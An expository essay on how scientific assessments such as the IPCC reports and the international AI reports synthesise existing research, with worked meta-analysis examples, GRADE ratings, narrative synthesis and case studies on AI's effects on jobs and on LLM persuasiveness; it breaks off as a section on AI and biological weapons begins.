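# Scientific assessments of existing knowledge: what they add to primary research and how they inform AI governance

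## What a scientific assessment is and why it collects no new data

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing knowledge, made to inform decisions on a public question. Governments tend to ask for one when a decision depends on a large and partly contradictory body of research that officials have no time to read and often lack the training to judge. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. There are now two assessments of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other is the *Preliminary Report*, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, issued in July 2026. The UN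 General Assembly created this panel of 40 experts in 2025.

The bodies that produce scientific assessments define them in similar terms. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that covers biodiversity as the IPCC covers climate, calls an assessment "a critical evaluation of the state of knowledge by independent experts" and adds that these experts work in steps with government representatives and other interested parties. In its guide to producing assessments, IPBES (2018) states that the work involves no new primary research. The IPCC (2024), in the fact sheet *What is the IPCC?*, describes its task as giving policymakers regular assessments of the science of climate change, its impacts and risks, and the options for responding. In a companion sheet on the literature it uses, the IPCC (2024) says that it does no research, runs no models and takes no measurements of the climate or the weather.

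Scientific assessments come from environmental policy, where experts assessed first the ozone layer and then the climate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. In the 1990s the Global Biodiversity Assessment attempted something similar for biodiversity, and Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy*, describe how it relied on peer review and on its distance from the politics of the biodiversity treaty. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment followed in 2005, and IPBES, founded in 2012, took both it and the IPCC as models. About 150 experts analysed more than 15,000 publications for IPBES's *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services*, which governments approved in 2019. A similar assessment of AI began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, when the UK government commissioned the first *International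 AI Safety Report*.

### Primary research and the ways of reviewing it

An assessment differs from similar kinds of research in the material it starts with, what people do with that material, and what they produce.

| Kind of work | What goes in | What people do with it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary research | People, machines or materials under study | Run an experiment, a survey or a test | New observations, and a finding about the cases studied |
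| Systematic review | Every study that meets rules stated in advance | Search, select and appraise by those rules | An account of what the eligible studies found and how far to trust them |
| Meta-analysis | Numerical results of several comparable studies | Combine them statistically | One estimate with a margin of error |
| Narrative review | Studies that the author considers important | Compare and interpret them in prose | An argued overview of a field |
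| Assessment | All of the above, plus official and company documents | Weigh the whole record against a public question, then revise after outside review | Findings with their degree of certainty, disagreements and gaps |

Researchers who randomly assign some students to an AI tutor and others to an ordinary class, then compare test scores, are doing primary research because the trial produces new data. Another team may write a systematic review of existing studies on AI tutors. The team first sets rules, such as which databases, years and study designs to cover, and then must include every study that meets them. If enough of those studies measured similar things, the team can add a meta-analysis and report an average effect. A professor who surveys the field using the papers she thinks matter is writing a narrative review, which may be wiser than the systematic one but is much harder for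 anyone else to check. Narrative synthesis means combining findings in reasoned prose. Despite its name, it isn't confined to the narrative review row of the table, since systematic reviewers also use it when studies differ too much to pool.

An education minister, however, needs to decide whether to put the tutors into schools. The UN Panel cites a randomised trial in which an AI tutor outperformed in-class active learning, and a systematic review of tutoring systems in schools. But its finding for policymakers is that benefits in education depend on how teachers use AI. To support this, the Panel considers evidence on learning together with evidence on teachers. About a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024, and those who did not use it most often named a lack of knowledge and skills as the barrier. A trial that measures how much students learn from a tutor reveals little about a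 school system whose teachers have never worked with one.

Applying the studies to the minister's question takes judgement, which most clearly separates an assessment from a systematic review. IPBES lists "expert judgement" among the components of an assessment, next to review and synthesis. A second team that follows the rules of a systematic review should arrive at roughly the same set of studies, but a second group of experts might weigh the same evidence differently and have no rule to justify their choice. This is why most assessments have elaborate procedures, including balanced author teams and repeated rounds of review.

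### Why assessment authors run no experiments

Scientific assessments collect no new data mainly because the people who write them would then have to judge their own work. Suppose the UN Panel ran its own test of whether AI agents deceive their users, and then had to weigh that test against twenty others. Readers could not tell whether the Panel trusted its own result because the test was good or because the Panel had run it.

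Relying on existing work also makes an assessment easier to check. The IPCC sets dates by which journals must have accepted a paper for it to be included. For the Sixth Assessment Report, these fell roughly one to three months before the final draft was complete. Every chapter carries full citations so that readers can consult the originals, and reviewers can request copies of material that is hard to find. If a measurement first appeared in the assessment itself, readers would have no original to consult, and no separate reviewers would have examined it.

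The rule protects the institution better than it protects the individuals. People who know a field well enough to judge it have usually published in it. The UN Panel cites papers by its own members Bernhard Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone, and it repeatedly relies on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel. This isn't improper, and excluding everyone with a stake in the literature would exclude most of the people able to assess it. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), addresses the problem by requiring candidates for the Panel to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they stand, and members to keep declaring them. A declared interest can still affect a member's judgement, but others can take it into account when deciding how much weight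 to give that judgement.

The distinction between new and existing data is also not always clear. IPBES allows its authors to re-analyse data and models to address specific questions, which can produce new results from existing observations. Bengio and colleagues drew on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. Because other organisations did this research, the writing team could still, in principle, evaluate it independently. How well this separation works depends on how much time outsiders have had to examine the research before the assessment relies on it.

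### New inference from old data

An assessment can contain claims that appear in none of its sources. The clearest example in the UN Panel's report is about jobs. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw relative employment declines of roughly 15%. Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. An official who saw only one of these results would be either alarmed or reassured. The UN Panel compares them and infers that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The Panel needed no new data to make this inference, but neither group of researchers could have made it from its own data alone.

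This inference is open to question. The American figure covers young workers in exposed occupations, while the Panel reports the Danish result without an age limit. Part of the difference could come from who was in the sample or how each team measured exposure, and it is hard to isolate the role of institutions from only two countries. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel takes the safer view that current research permits no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. The comparison still gives a minister in a third country a reason not to treat the American figure as a forecast for their own.

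Assessors must first decide what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. The Sixth Assessment Report cites over 66,000 sources, not all of them journal articles. The IPCC also accepts reports from governments, industry and research institutions, and gives authors who use them a special responsibility to check their quality. Judging sources matters more in AI, because developers hold much of the relevant information. The UN Panel's reference list includes randomised trials, company safety policies and Reuters stories. A company's account of its own model may be the only evidence on a point and still deserve less trust than a trial.

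Assessment authors also say how sure they are. IPCC authors grade their confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees, which the writer of a single paper can hardly do for a whole field. Assessment authors also report gaps in the research. The gaps the UN Panel lists include whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, and whether the instruments that governments and companies use to govern AI work. The Panel counts over 40 types of these instruments and finds little evidence of their real-world effect. To establish such a gap, someone has to review the whole body of research and find no answer.

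### Tests, indicators and recommendations

Several other organisations do primary research on AI and publish long reports that can easily be mistaken for assessments. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. The UN Panel uses METR's measurements to report that the length of certain software tasks within reach of leading systems has been doubling every four to seven months. The Panel adds that, if the rate holds, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. An organisation that does primary research can also support an assessment. The AI Security Institute provides staff for the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

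The Stanford AI Index is a yearly collection of indicators. The UN Panel uses its count of notable AI models released in 2025, of which 59 came from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The private sector produced 91% of the total. From these counts, the Panel argues that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, which is the kind of conclusion people read an assessment for.

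Commissions, finally, make recommendations. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a UN advisory body, urged governments to set up an international scientific panel on AI, among other measures. When governments agreed to do so, they separated assessment from policy discussion. The UN General Assembly charged the Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss the Panel's annual report and how to respond to it.

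### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

The phrase for this division of labour comes from the IPCC, and both AI assessments have adopted the idea. The IPCC says that authors may present projections under different scenarios, describe risks and discuss the implications of possible responses, but they do not tell policymakers what actions to take. In practice, this often means writing in conditionals. For example, scientists can estimate how fast emissions must fall if warming is to stay below a given level, but somebody accountable has to choose which level to accept.

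Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an AI example. The UN Panel notes that these models let a country keep sensitive data within its borders and that the developer cannot withdraw access. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot monitor or stop misuse. A government that accepts these findings could still choose to subsidise open models, restrict them or leave them alone.

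The rule began partly as a political settlement. The IPCC's first mandate included policy response strategies, and one of its working groups debated policy alternatives during the first cycle. Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that several developing countries objected because they worried that a body with so many participants from the global North would become the main place for designing climate policy. Treaty drafting moved to a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the IPCC came to describe itself as a scientific body.

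Assessments sometimes come close to recommending policy. The UN Panel calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, states and scientists "critical", judges the existing ones partial and ad hoc, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". This stops just short of a recommendation, and the panel is itself a UN body. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose job allows him to call for action outright, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported.

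A deeper objection is that even a scrupulous assessment steers policy, because someone has chosen its questions. Mahony's history of the IPCC offers two cases. One is the "burning embers" diagram, which uses bands of blurred colour to show at what levels of warming various impacts set in. It was meant to let policymakers judge what counts as dangerous, but its reviewers disagreed about where science stopped. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying the evidence could inform that judgement came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the diagram far too conservative. For a later edition, a German reviewer wanted closer engagement with the 2°C target.

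The second case concerns bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, a largely unproven way of removing carbon dioxide from the air by burning plants for energy and burying the emissions. Many of the low-emission pathways in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report relied on it heavily, and it has appeared increasingly in national plans since 2015. The scholars Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argue that the IPCC meant to describe the available options but ended up narrowing them. Mahony finds this persuasive. The order of events suggests that the IPCC had some influence, but governments facing the same targets and consulting the same economic models might have chosen the technology without it.

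Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch reply that assessment authors should act as map-makers, setting out several routes, their side effects and the values that would favour each. This is good advice, but it does not fully answer the objection. As Mahony observes, the pathways that relied on bioenergy were themselves an attempt to keep options open, and they still left out whatever the models could not represent, such as a deliberate end to economic growth.

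The same complaint applies to the AI assessments. Governments limited the UN Panel to non-military uses, so its findings do not cover autonomous weapons. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. A minister who reads only the newer edition will find a section on cyberattacks but none on copyright, and may well conclude that cyberattacks matter more.

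So the objection succeeds against any claim that an assessment is neutral. It is weaker against the narrower claim that informing a choice differs from making it, as the open-weight example shows. In practice, the objection means that readers should know who set the questions and what fell outside them. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment openly described the boundaries, scale and framing of an assessment as matters for negotiation. Both AI assessments state their exclusions, and Bengio and colleagues justify theirs on the grounds that uncertainty is high at the frontier and that the UN Panel covers the broader ground.

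### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

If neutrality is not possible, users need another standard for judging an assessment. The usual one comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), who asked in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* why only some scientific information leads to action. They named three qualities, which *From regional climate models to usable information* restates from the group's earlier work. Information is credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it bears on the decision its users face. It is legitimate if those who produced it did so fairly and without bias, and took account of the values and interests of the people it affects.

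Cash and colleagues concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three together. The support for this is broad but qualitative. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that it rests on more than 30 case studies, and in a companion paper Cash and colleagues discuss examples including water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Such cases can show how a lack of legitimacy keeps sound science from being used, but not how much more influence it would have if its legitimacy increased.

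These terms help explain much of the procedure around assessments. The ban on new data serves credibility. When governments help set the scope, the report is more likely to answer a question they have. Legitimacy explains why the UN General Assembly required one co-chair from a developed and one from a developing country, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality.

The three can also conflict. The IPCC left some extreme projections of sea-level rise out of its Fourth Assessment Report because they were too uncertain, which protected its credibility. Mahony reports that Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues thought this did policymakers a disservice, since the people responsible for a coastal city want to know about a possible rise of several metres even if it is unlikely according to the best models.

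## What combining studies statistically can settle

When several teams have measured the same thing, assessment authors can go beyond comparing the results by eye and pool them statistically in a meta-analysis. More often, they cite an existing one. The usual guide to the method is Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of health research. Its chapter on the subject, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), opens by warning that a pooled result can mislead badly unless reviewers first define the question, set rules for choosing studies and assess each study's risk of bias.

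### From three trials to one estimate

Suppose three research teams each randomly assign pupils to an AI tutor or an ordinary class, then compare test scores at the end of term. The teams use different tests, so a reviewer cannot compare their raw points. The reviewer converts each result into an effect size by dividing the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the tutored pupils average 53 points, the others average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.30.

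Each effect size has a standard error, which indicates how far chance alone could have moved it. On this scale, a standard error of 0.10 implies a total of about 400 pupils split into two equal groups, and 0.20 implies about 100. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.30 in Trial A, 0.10 in Trial B and −0.10 in the smaller Trial C. The standard error is 0.10 for A and B, and 0.20 for C. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so Trial A's runs from 0.10 to 0.50, while the intervals for B and C both include zero. Someone who counted votes would conclude that the tutor worked in one trial out of three.

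A meta-analysis uses the size of each effect and gives more weight to the more precise trials. In the most common method, the weight *w* of each trial is 1 divided by its squared standard error, or inverse variance. Trials A and B therefore get a weight of 100 each and Trial C gets 25. The pooled estimate is the weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i} = \frac{100(0.30) + 100(0.10) + 25(-0.10)}{225} = 0.167$$

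The pooled estimate's standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 1/15 = 0.067. This is smaller than any single trial's standard error, which is the main reason for pooling. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.30, so on this analysis the tutor appears to help.

### Measuring the disagreement

The three trials point in different directions, and a reviewer needs to know whether chance could explain that. The usual test statistic, Q, adds up each trial's squared distance from the pooled estimate, multiplied by its weight:

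$$Q = 100(0.133)^2 + 100(0.067)^2 + 25(0.267)^2 = 4.0$$

If all three tutors had the same true effect, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one, which is 2. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so it is weak evidence of heterogeneity. But Deeks and colleagues caution that the test often misses real differences when studies are few or small.

Another measure, I², expresses the excess as a share of the total, which here is (4 − 2)/4, or 50%. Roughly half of the variation among the results therefore reflects something other than chance. In the handbook's rough guide, 50% falls in both the "moderate" and "substantial" bands for heterogeneity. I² is easy to misread as the size of the disagreement. If each trial had found the same effect as it did but with four times as many pupils, Q would rise to 16 and I² to 88%, even though the effects would be no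 further apart.

### Two defensible models

The calculation so far is a fixed-effect analysis, whose interval usually rests on the assumption that every trial estimates one true effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary from place to place and estimates the centre of that distribution. DerSimonian and Laird devised the simplest version, which first estimates the variance of the true effects, τ²:

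$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i} = \frac{4 - 2}{225 - 91.7} = 0.015$$

Here *k* is the number of trials. The reviewer adds 0.015 to each trial's own variance and recalculates the weights, which makes them more equal.

| Trial | Effect size | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 (44%) | 40 (41%) |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 (44%) | 40 (41%) |
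| C | −0.10 | 0.20 | 25 (11%) | 18 (19%) |
| Pooled estimate (95% interval) | | | 0.167 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.144 (−0.05 to 0.34) |

The fixed-effect and random-effects models produce nearly the same estimate, but only the random-effects interval includes zero. Without making an arithmetic error, one reviewer could report that AI tutors raise test scores and another that the evidence is inconclusive.

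The two models estimate different things, but *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) warns that people treat them as interchangeable because their formulas are similar. The fixed-effect result summarises the three trials that took place. The random-effects result is the better guide for an education minister who wants to know about schools where nobody has run a trial. Taken at face value, that result implies that a tutor would lower scores in about one setting in eight. But three trials are far too few to estimate τ² well, so that figure could be badly wrong. Deeks and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing a model, but they say reviewers should never base the choice on the heterogeneity test.

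Under either model, the trials make an average gain much above a third of a standard deviation look unlikely, which would matter to a minister whose supplier had promised twice that.

### Are language models more persuasive than people?

Real meta-analyses involve the same difficulties, with messier data. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether language models are more persuasive than humans. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, searched five databases for experiments that compared the two directly. They found 112 separate records, read 49 papers in full and kept seven. They excluded most of the others because of their study design, and four because they lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not supply enough when asked.

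The seven studies provided 12 effect sizes from 17,422 participants. A random-effects analysis gave a pooled effect of 0.02 in favour of the language models, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The measure was Hedges' *g*, which is like the effect size above but corrected for small samples. Given this interval, an average advantage of even a tenth of a standard deviation for either side is unlikely.

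However, I² was 76%, so "no difference on average" does not mean that models and people performed alike in each experiment. Participants in some studies read a single message by GPT-3, a model from 2020, while those in others talked with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in 2025. One experiment measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, others measured changes in political attitudes, and two measured how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed.

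Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the format and the subject explained the variation between studies. None of the three made a statistically significant difference when tested alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, and in the combined analysis conversation was much more persuasive than a single message. But the researchers fitted six coefficients to 12 data points, and they warn of overfitting. In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, the reverse of the result in the simpler comparison.

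The factors are hard to separate in this meta-analysis because only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, and its conversations were all about politics while its single messages were all about health. An assessment could fairly cite the meta-analysis for the claim that models up to early 2025 roughly matched human persuaders on average. It offers much weaker support for any claim about which format is more dangerous, and it covers no models released after its search ended in May 2025.

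### Missing studies and shared data

Pooling can only use results that researchers have made available. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Small studies are especially vulnerable, because a team with 100 pupils and a disappointing result may never write it up. If Trial C had not been published, the fixed-effect estimate would rise from 0.167 to 0.20, and even the random-effects interval would just exclude zero. Both models would then support the conclusion that the tutor works, and readers could not detect the mistake from the remaining data.

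Reviewers look for indirect signs of missing studies. Egger's test checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies would have to be missing to explain a lopsided pattern. In the persuasion meta-analysis, Egger's test indicated such a difference (p = .018), but trim-and-fill added no studies, and Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. That conclusion seems too confident given only 12 estimates that vary so much for other reasons. Bias in small studies also matters because random-effects models give those studies relatively more weight and so amplify it, as Deeks and colleagues point out.

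Studies that share data create the opposite problem, because the same evidence counts more than once. Suppose a second team re-analyses the data from Trial A and publishes the same result, and a reviewer includes both papers. The fixed-effect estimate rises to 0.21 and its interval narrows to between 0.10 and 0.32, although the second team tested no new pupils.

Estimates can also overlap less obviously, by sharing a control group. In an experiment with 25,982 American adults, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared people who read a message by one of 24 language models with a single control group that read no message. If people in that control group happened to agree unusually strongly with the policies, all 24 models would look less persuasive than they are. A reviewer who treated the 24 estimates as separate experiments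 would therefore overstate the precision of their average. The shared error matters less for the experiment's own question, whether larger models are more persuasive, because it shifts the estimates for large and small models by the same amount.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

A confidence interval accounts for chance and, in a random-effects analysis, for variation between settings, but not for bad measurement, missing studies or participants who differ from the people a policy would affect. Medical reviewers deal with these problems separately through GRADE, a system that over 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

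Reviewers rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then move the rating down, usually by one level for each serious problem. The possible problems are:

- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies
- unexplained inconsistency among the results
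- indirectness, such as participants or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- imprecision
- publication bias

Reviewers can also raise their rating of how certain the evidence is, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

In one of the handbook's examples, wearing compression stockings on long flights cut the risk of symptomless blood clots from about 10 to 1 per 1,000 among low-risk travellers, and the reviewers rated that evidence high. The stockings also reduced swelling by an average of 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers rated this evidence low despite the large effect and narrow interval, because nobody had validated the scale and the people scoring the swelling knew who had worn the stockings.

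Under GRADE, reviewers of the invented tutor trials would start by rating the evidence high. They might take off one level because the trials disagree and another because the random-effects interval runs from slight harm to a useful gain. The evidence would then be rated low, which Cochrane (2021) defines to mean that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. Other reviewers might judge that only one level should come off, but GRADE requires them to write down their reasons. Its ratings describe the evidence behind an estimate, unlike the scales that tie words such as "likely" to probabilities.

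### Where an average misleads

The UN Panel sets American and Danish employment studies side by side, one of which found a fall of roughly 15% and the other no effect. Their midpoint is a fall of about 7.5%, which is not close to what either research team observed. Deeks and colleagues warn more generally that a pooled estimate may be an effect that does not exist in any population.

Weighting the studies by inverse variance would make the problem worse. The Danish estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%, which implies a standard error of about one percentage point. If the American figure had a standard error of three points (an invented number), a fixed-effect analysis would give a combined fall of 1.5%. The Danish result would dominate because it is more precise, even though it addresses a different question.

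The American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or assist with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The study's August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%, meaning that employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

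The headline figures from successive versions of the study, 13%, 16% and 19%, suggest a steadier rise than the data support. The first two came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the latest is a simple comparison. By that comparison, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has since grown to 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release.

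*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, compared people and workplaces that used AI chatbots with similar ones that did not. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours up to December 2024. Workers who used chatbots fared no differently in pay or hours from those who did not. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use showed no distinct change in employment, even among workers early in their careers.

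Humlum and Vestergaard found the American pattern in Denmark too, a result the UN Panel leaves out of its comparison. Early-career employment declined in exposed occupations, but the decline wasn't concentrated in the firms that had adopted chatbots. The two researchers also describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to those in the United States. Both points weaken the Panel's suggestion that different institutions explain the different results.

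The Danish results do not prove, however, that AI had no part in the decline. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI later, or because it has lost work to a competitor that already has. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly point out that comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't can miss both anticipation and effects that spread through the wider economy. But the Danish results would look much the same if something other than AI were holding back young workers in exposed occupations.

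To pool results from the two countries, researchers would first have to make the same comparison in both. A Danish figure calculated in the same way as the American 19% would show whether the gap differs between the countries. American payroll records linked to a survey of which firms use AI would show whether those firms account for the gap.

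## Why written interpretation is still needed

A minister who has to decide this year how to help young workers cannot wait for researchers to make the same comparison in Denmark and the United States. She needs someone to explain which conclusions the existing studies make more or less likely, given their different samples and methods. Assessment authors do this through narrative synthesis, which makes up much of any assessment's text. Health researchers have argued for decades about how much readers should trust narrative synthesis.

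### What prose can do that pooling cannot

Health researchers generally rank systematic reviews above narrative ones. Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018) call this a mistake in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?* They distinguish problems that need data from problems that need clarification and insight. Finding out whether a drug prevents strokes in people over 70 takes data, and a systematic review with a meta-analysis suits that question well. Deciding whether a health service should offer the drug also requires knowing how many people need it, whether local clinics can supply it, what patients say about it and what the budget allows. No formula converts these into a common unit, so somebody has to explain in words how they relate to each other.

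Systematic reviewers also often cut hundreds or thousands of studies to a handful before they consider what those few mean, and the excluded studies may contain what a policymaker needs. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite an examination of the systematic reviews that a national centre in Norway produced for policymakers. In most cases, the evidence covered only a fraction of the relevant policy questions.

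Policymakers often need a causal explanation as well as an effect size. By the late 2010s, researchers had studied the remote care of heart failure patients in six very large trials, 32 systematic reviews and seven reviews of those reviews. Almost all of them called for more research on the same narrow question of how large the effect was. One of the three critics had instead reviewed why so few health services had adopted the technology, and attributed this to clinical, professional and institutional causes that further trials comparing care with and without it were unlikely to reveal. This example comes from an interested party, but the repeated requests for more trials across 32 systematic reviews do suggest that the field had stopped learning much from such reviews.

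An explanation also helps readers judge whether a finding transfers to another setting. Greenhalgh and colleagues give the example of peer influence, which might help people quit smoking where society disapproves of the habit but fail where people still consider it sophisticated. A health minister who knows this can ask which description fits her country. Even a random-effects analysis of trials from both kinds of country would not show where her own falls in the range of effects.

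Some researchers who work on systematic reviews partly agree. *Time to rethink the systematic review catechism?* (Petticrew, 2015) argues that a closely focused question and a preference for stronger evidence work well for simple questions but may be too narrow for complex ones.

### What prose can hide

Readers of a narrative review cannot see what the author left out. Faggion, Bakas and Wasiak (2017), in *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews*, argue that systematic reviews may be less biased because they follow a strict method, and that researchers should prefer them for clinical questions. *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?* explains that preset rules reduce bias by stopping reviewers from gathering evidence selectively.

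Greenhalgh and colleagues accept that narrative reviewers may pick the evidence that suits them, but reply that a good reviewer selects judiciously, based on what matters for policy. That may be true, but it does not help a reader tell whether a particular reviewer is good. Their stronger argument is that reviewers should explain their perspective and how they chose their sources. They also note that commercial interests distort some systematic reviews that pass the usual quality checks, though a reader who doubts a systematic review can repeat its search.

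Prose can also hide a vote count. A writer who reports that "most studies found no effect" may only have counted how many results were statistically significant. In the invented trials, counting the direction of each result instead would raise the tutor's score from one in three to two in three. In *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) accept counting directions when reviewers have no better method, but only to answer whether there is any evidence of an effect, because it cannot show how large the effect is.

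Campbell and colleagues estimate that 32% of systematic reviews of health interventions do no meta-analysis. The authors of such reviews often fail to describe how they reached their conclusions or to link them clearly to the data. SWiM is a checklist of nine items meant to correct this. Reviewers should state:

- how they grouped the studies, and whether they changed the groups after writing their protocol
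- what common measure they used for the results
- how they combined the findings
- how they decided which studies to emphasise
- how they examined disagreement between the studies
- how they judged the certainty of the evidence
- how they chose to present the results in tables and graphs
- what they found, and which studies support each finding
- how the limits of the method affect the answer

A reviewer can follow every item on the checklist and still make a poor choice, but readers can then see the choice and object. The checklist covers only numerical studies of the effects of interventions, whereas a chapter of an AI assessment may also draw on company policies, security incidents and legal texts. Assessment authors could nonetheless adopt several of its practices, above all saying which evidence they put first and why.

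### Judgement inside the numbers

Statistical results, like prose, depend on judgements that researchers make long before a number reaches a reviewer. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. Peer ratings of the quality of the analyses did not explain the spread. If only one team had published its analysis in the normal way, a meta-analyst could not have known what the other 28 would have found.

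Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out where such differences come from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from 31 countries. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever the result, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for different measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

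Breznau and colleagues then examined whether 107 features of the analyses and the teams, from statistical method to the researchers' views on immigration, could explain why the results differed. These features left 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior belief predicted what a team would find. Teams also interpreted their results differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

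Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could choose between measures of immigration and among six policy areas, including pensions and housing. He thinks distrusting social science because of the study would be an overreaction. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they set out to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

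Engzell's objection does not explain most of the spread. Breznau and colleagues included the policy area and the measure of immigration among the research design features they examined, and all those features together explained only 2.6% of the variation. But with so few teams, they could not have detected the effects of complicated combinations of choices, so a larger study might find a cause for some of the variation they call idiosyncratic.

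These experiments suggest that assessors cannot avoid judgement by reporting only numbers, because a confidence interval does not account for how another competent team's results might have differed. They do not show that prose is more reliable than statistics. They also concern observational data, where researchers must decide what to adjust for, and a randomised trial with a plan registered in advance leaves fewer such decisions open. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* adds a political reason for explaining disagreements, because people have for years used contradictory results to suggest that scientists have reached no consensus, and so to delay action on climate change.

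### Does AI help novices make biological weapons?

Governments want to know whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, and Bengio and colleagues note that even a study of AI assistance with weapons could breach treaties or national security laws. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-in tasks. Three kinds of evidence are relevant: the precautions AI companies have taken, the results of model tests, and studies of what people can do with a model's help.

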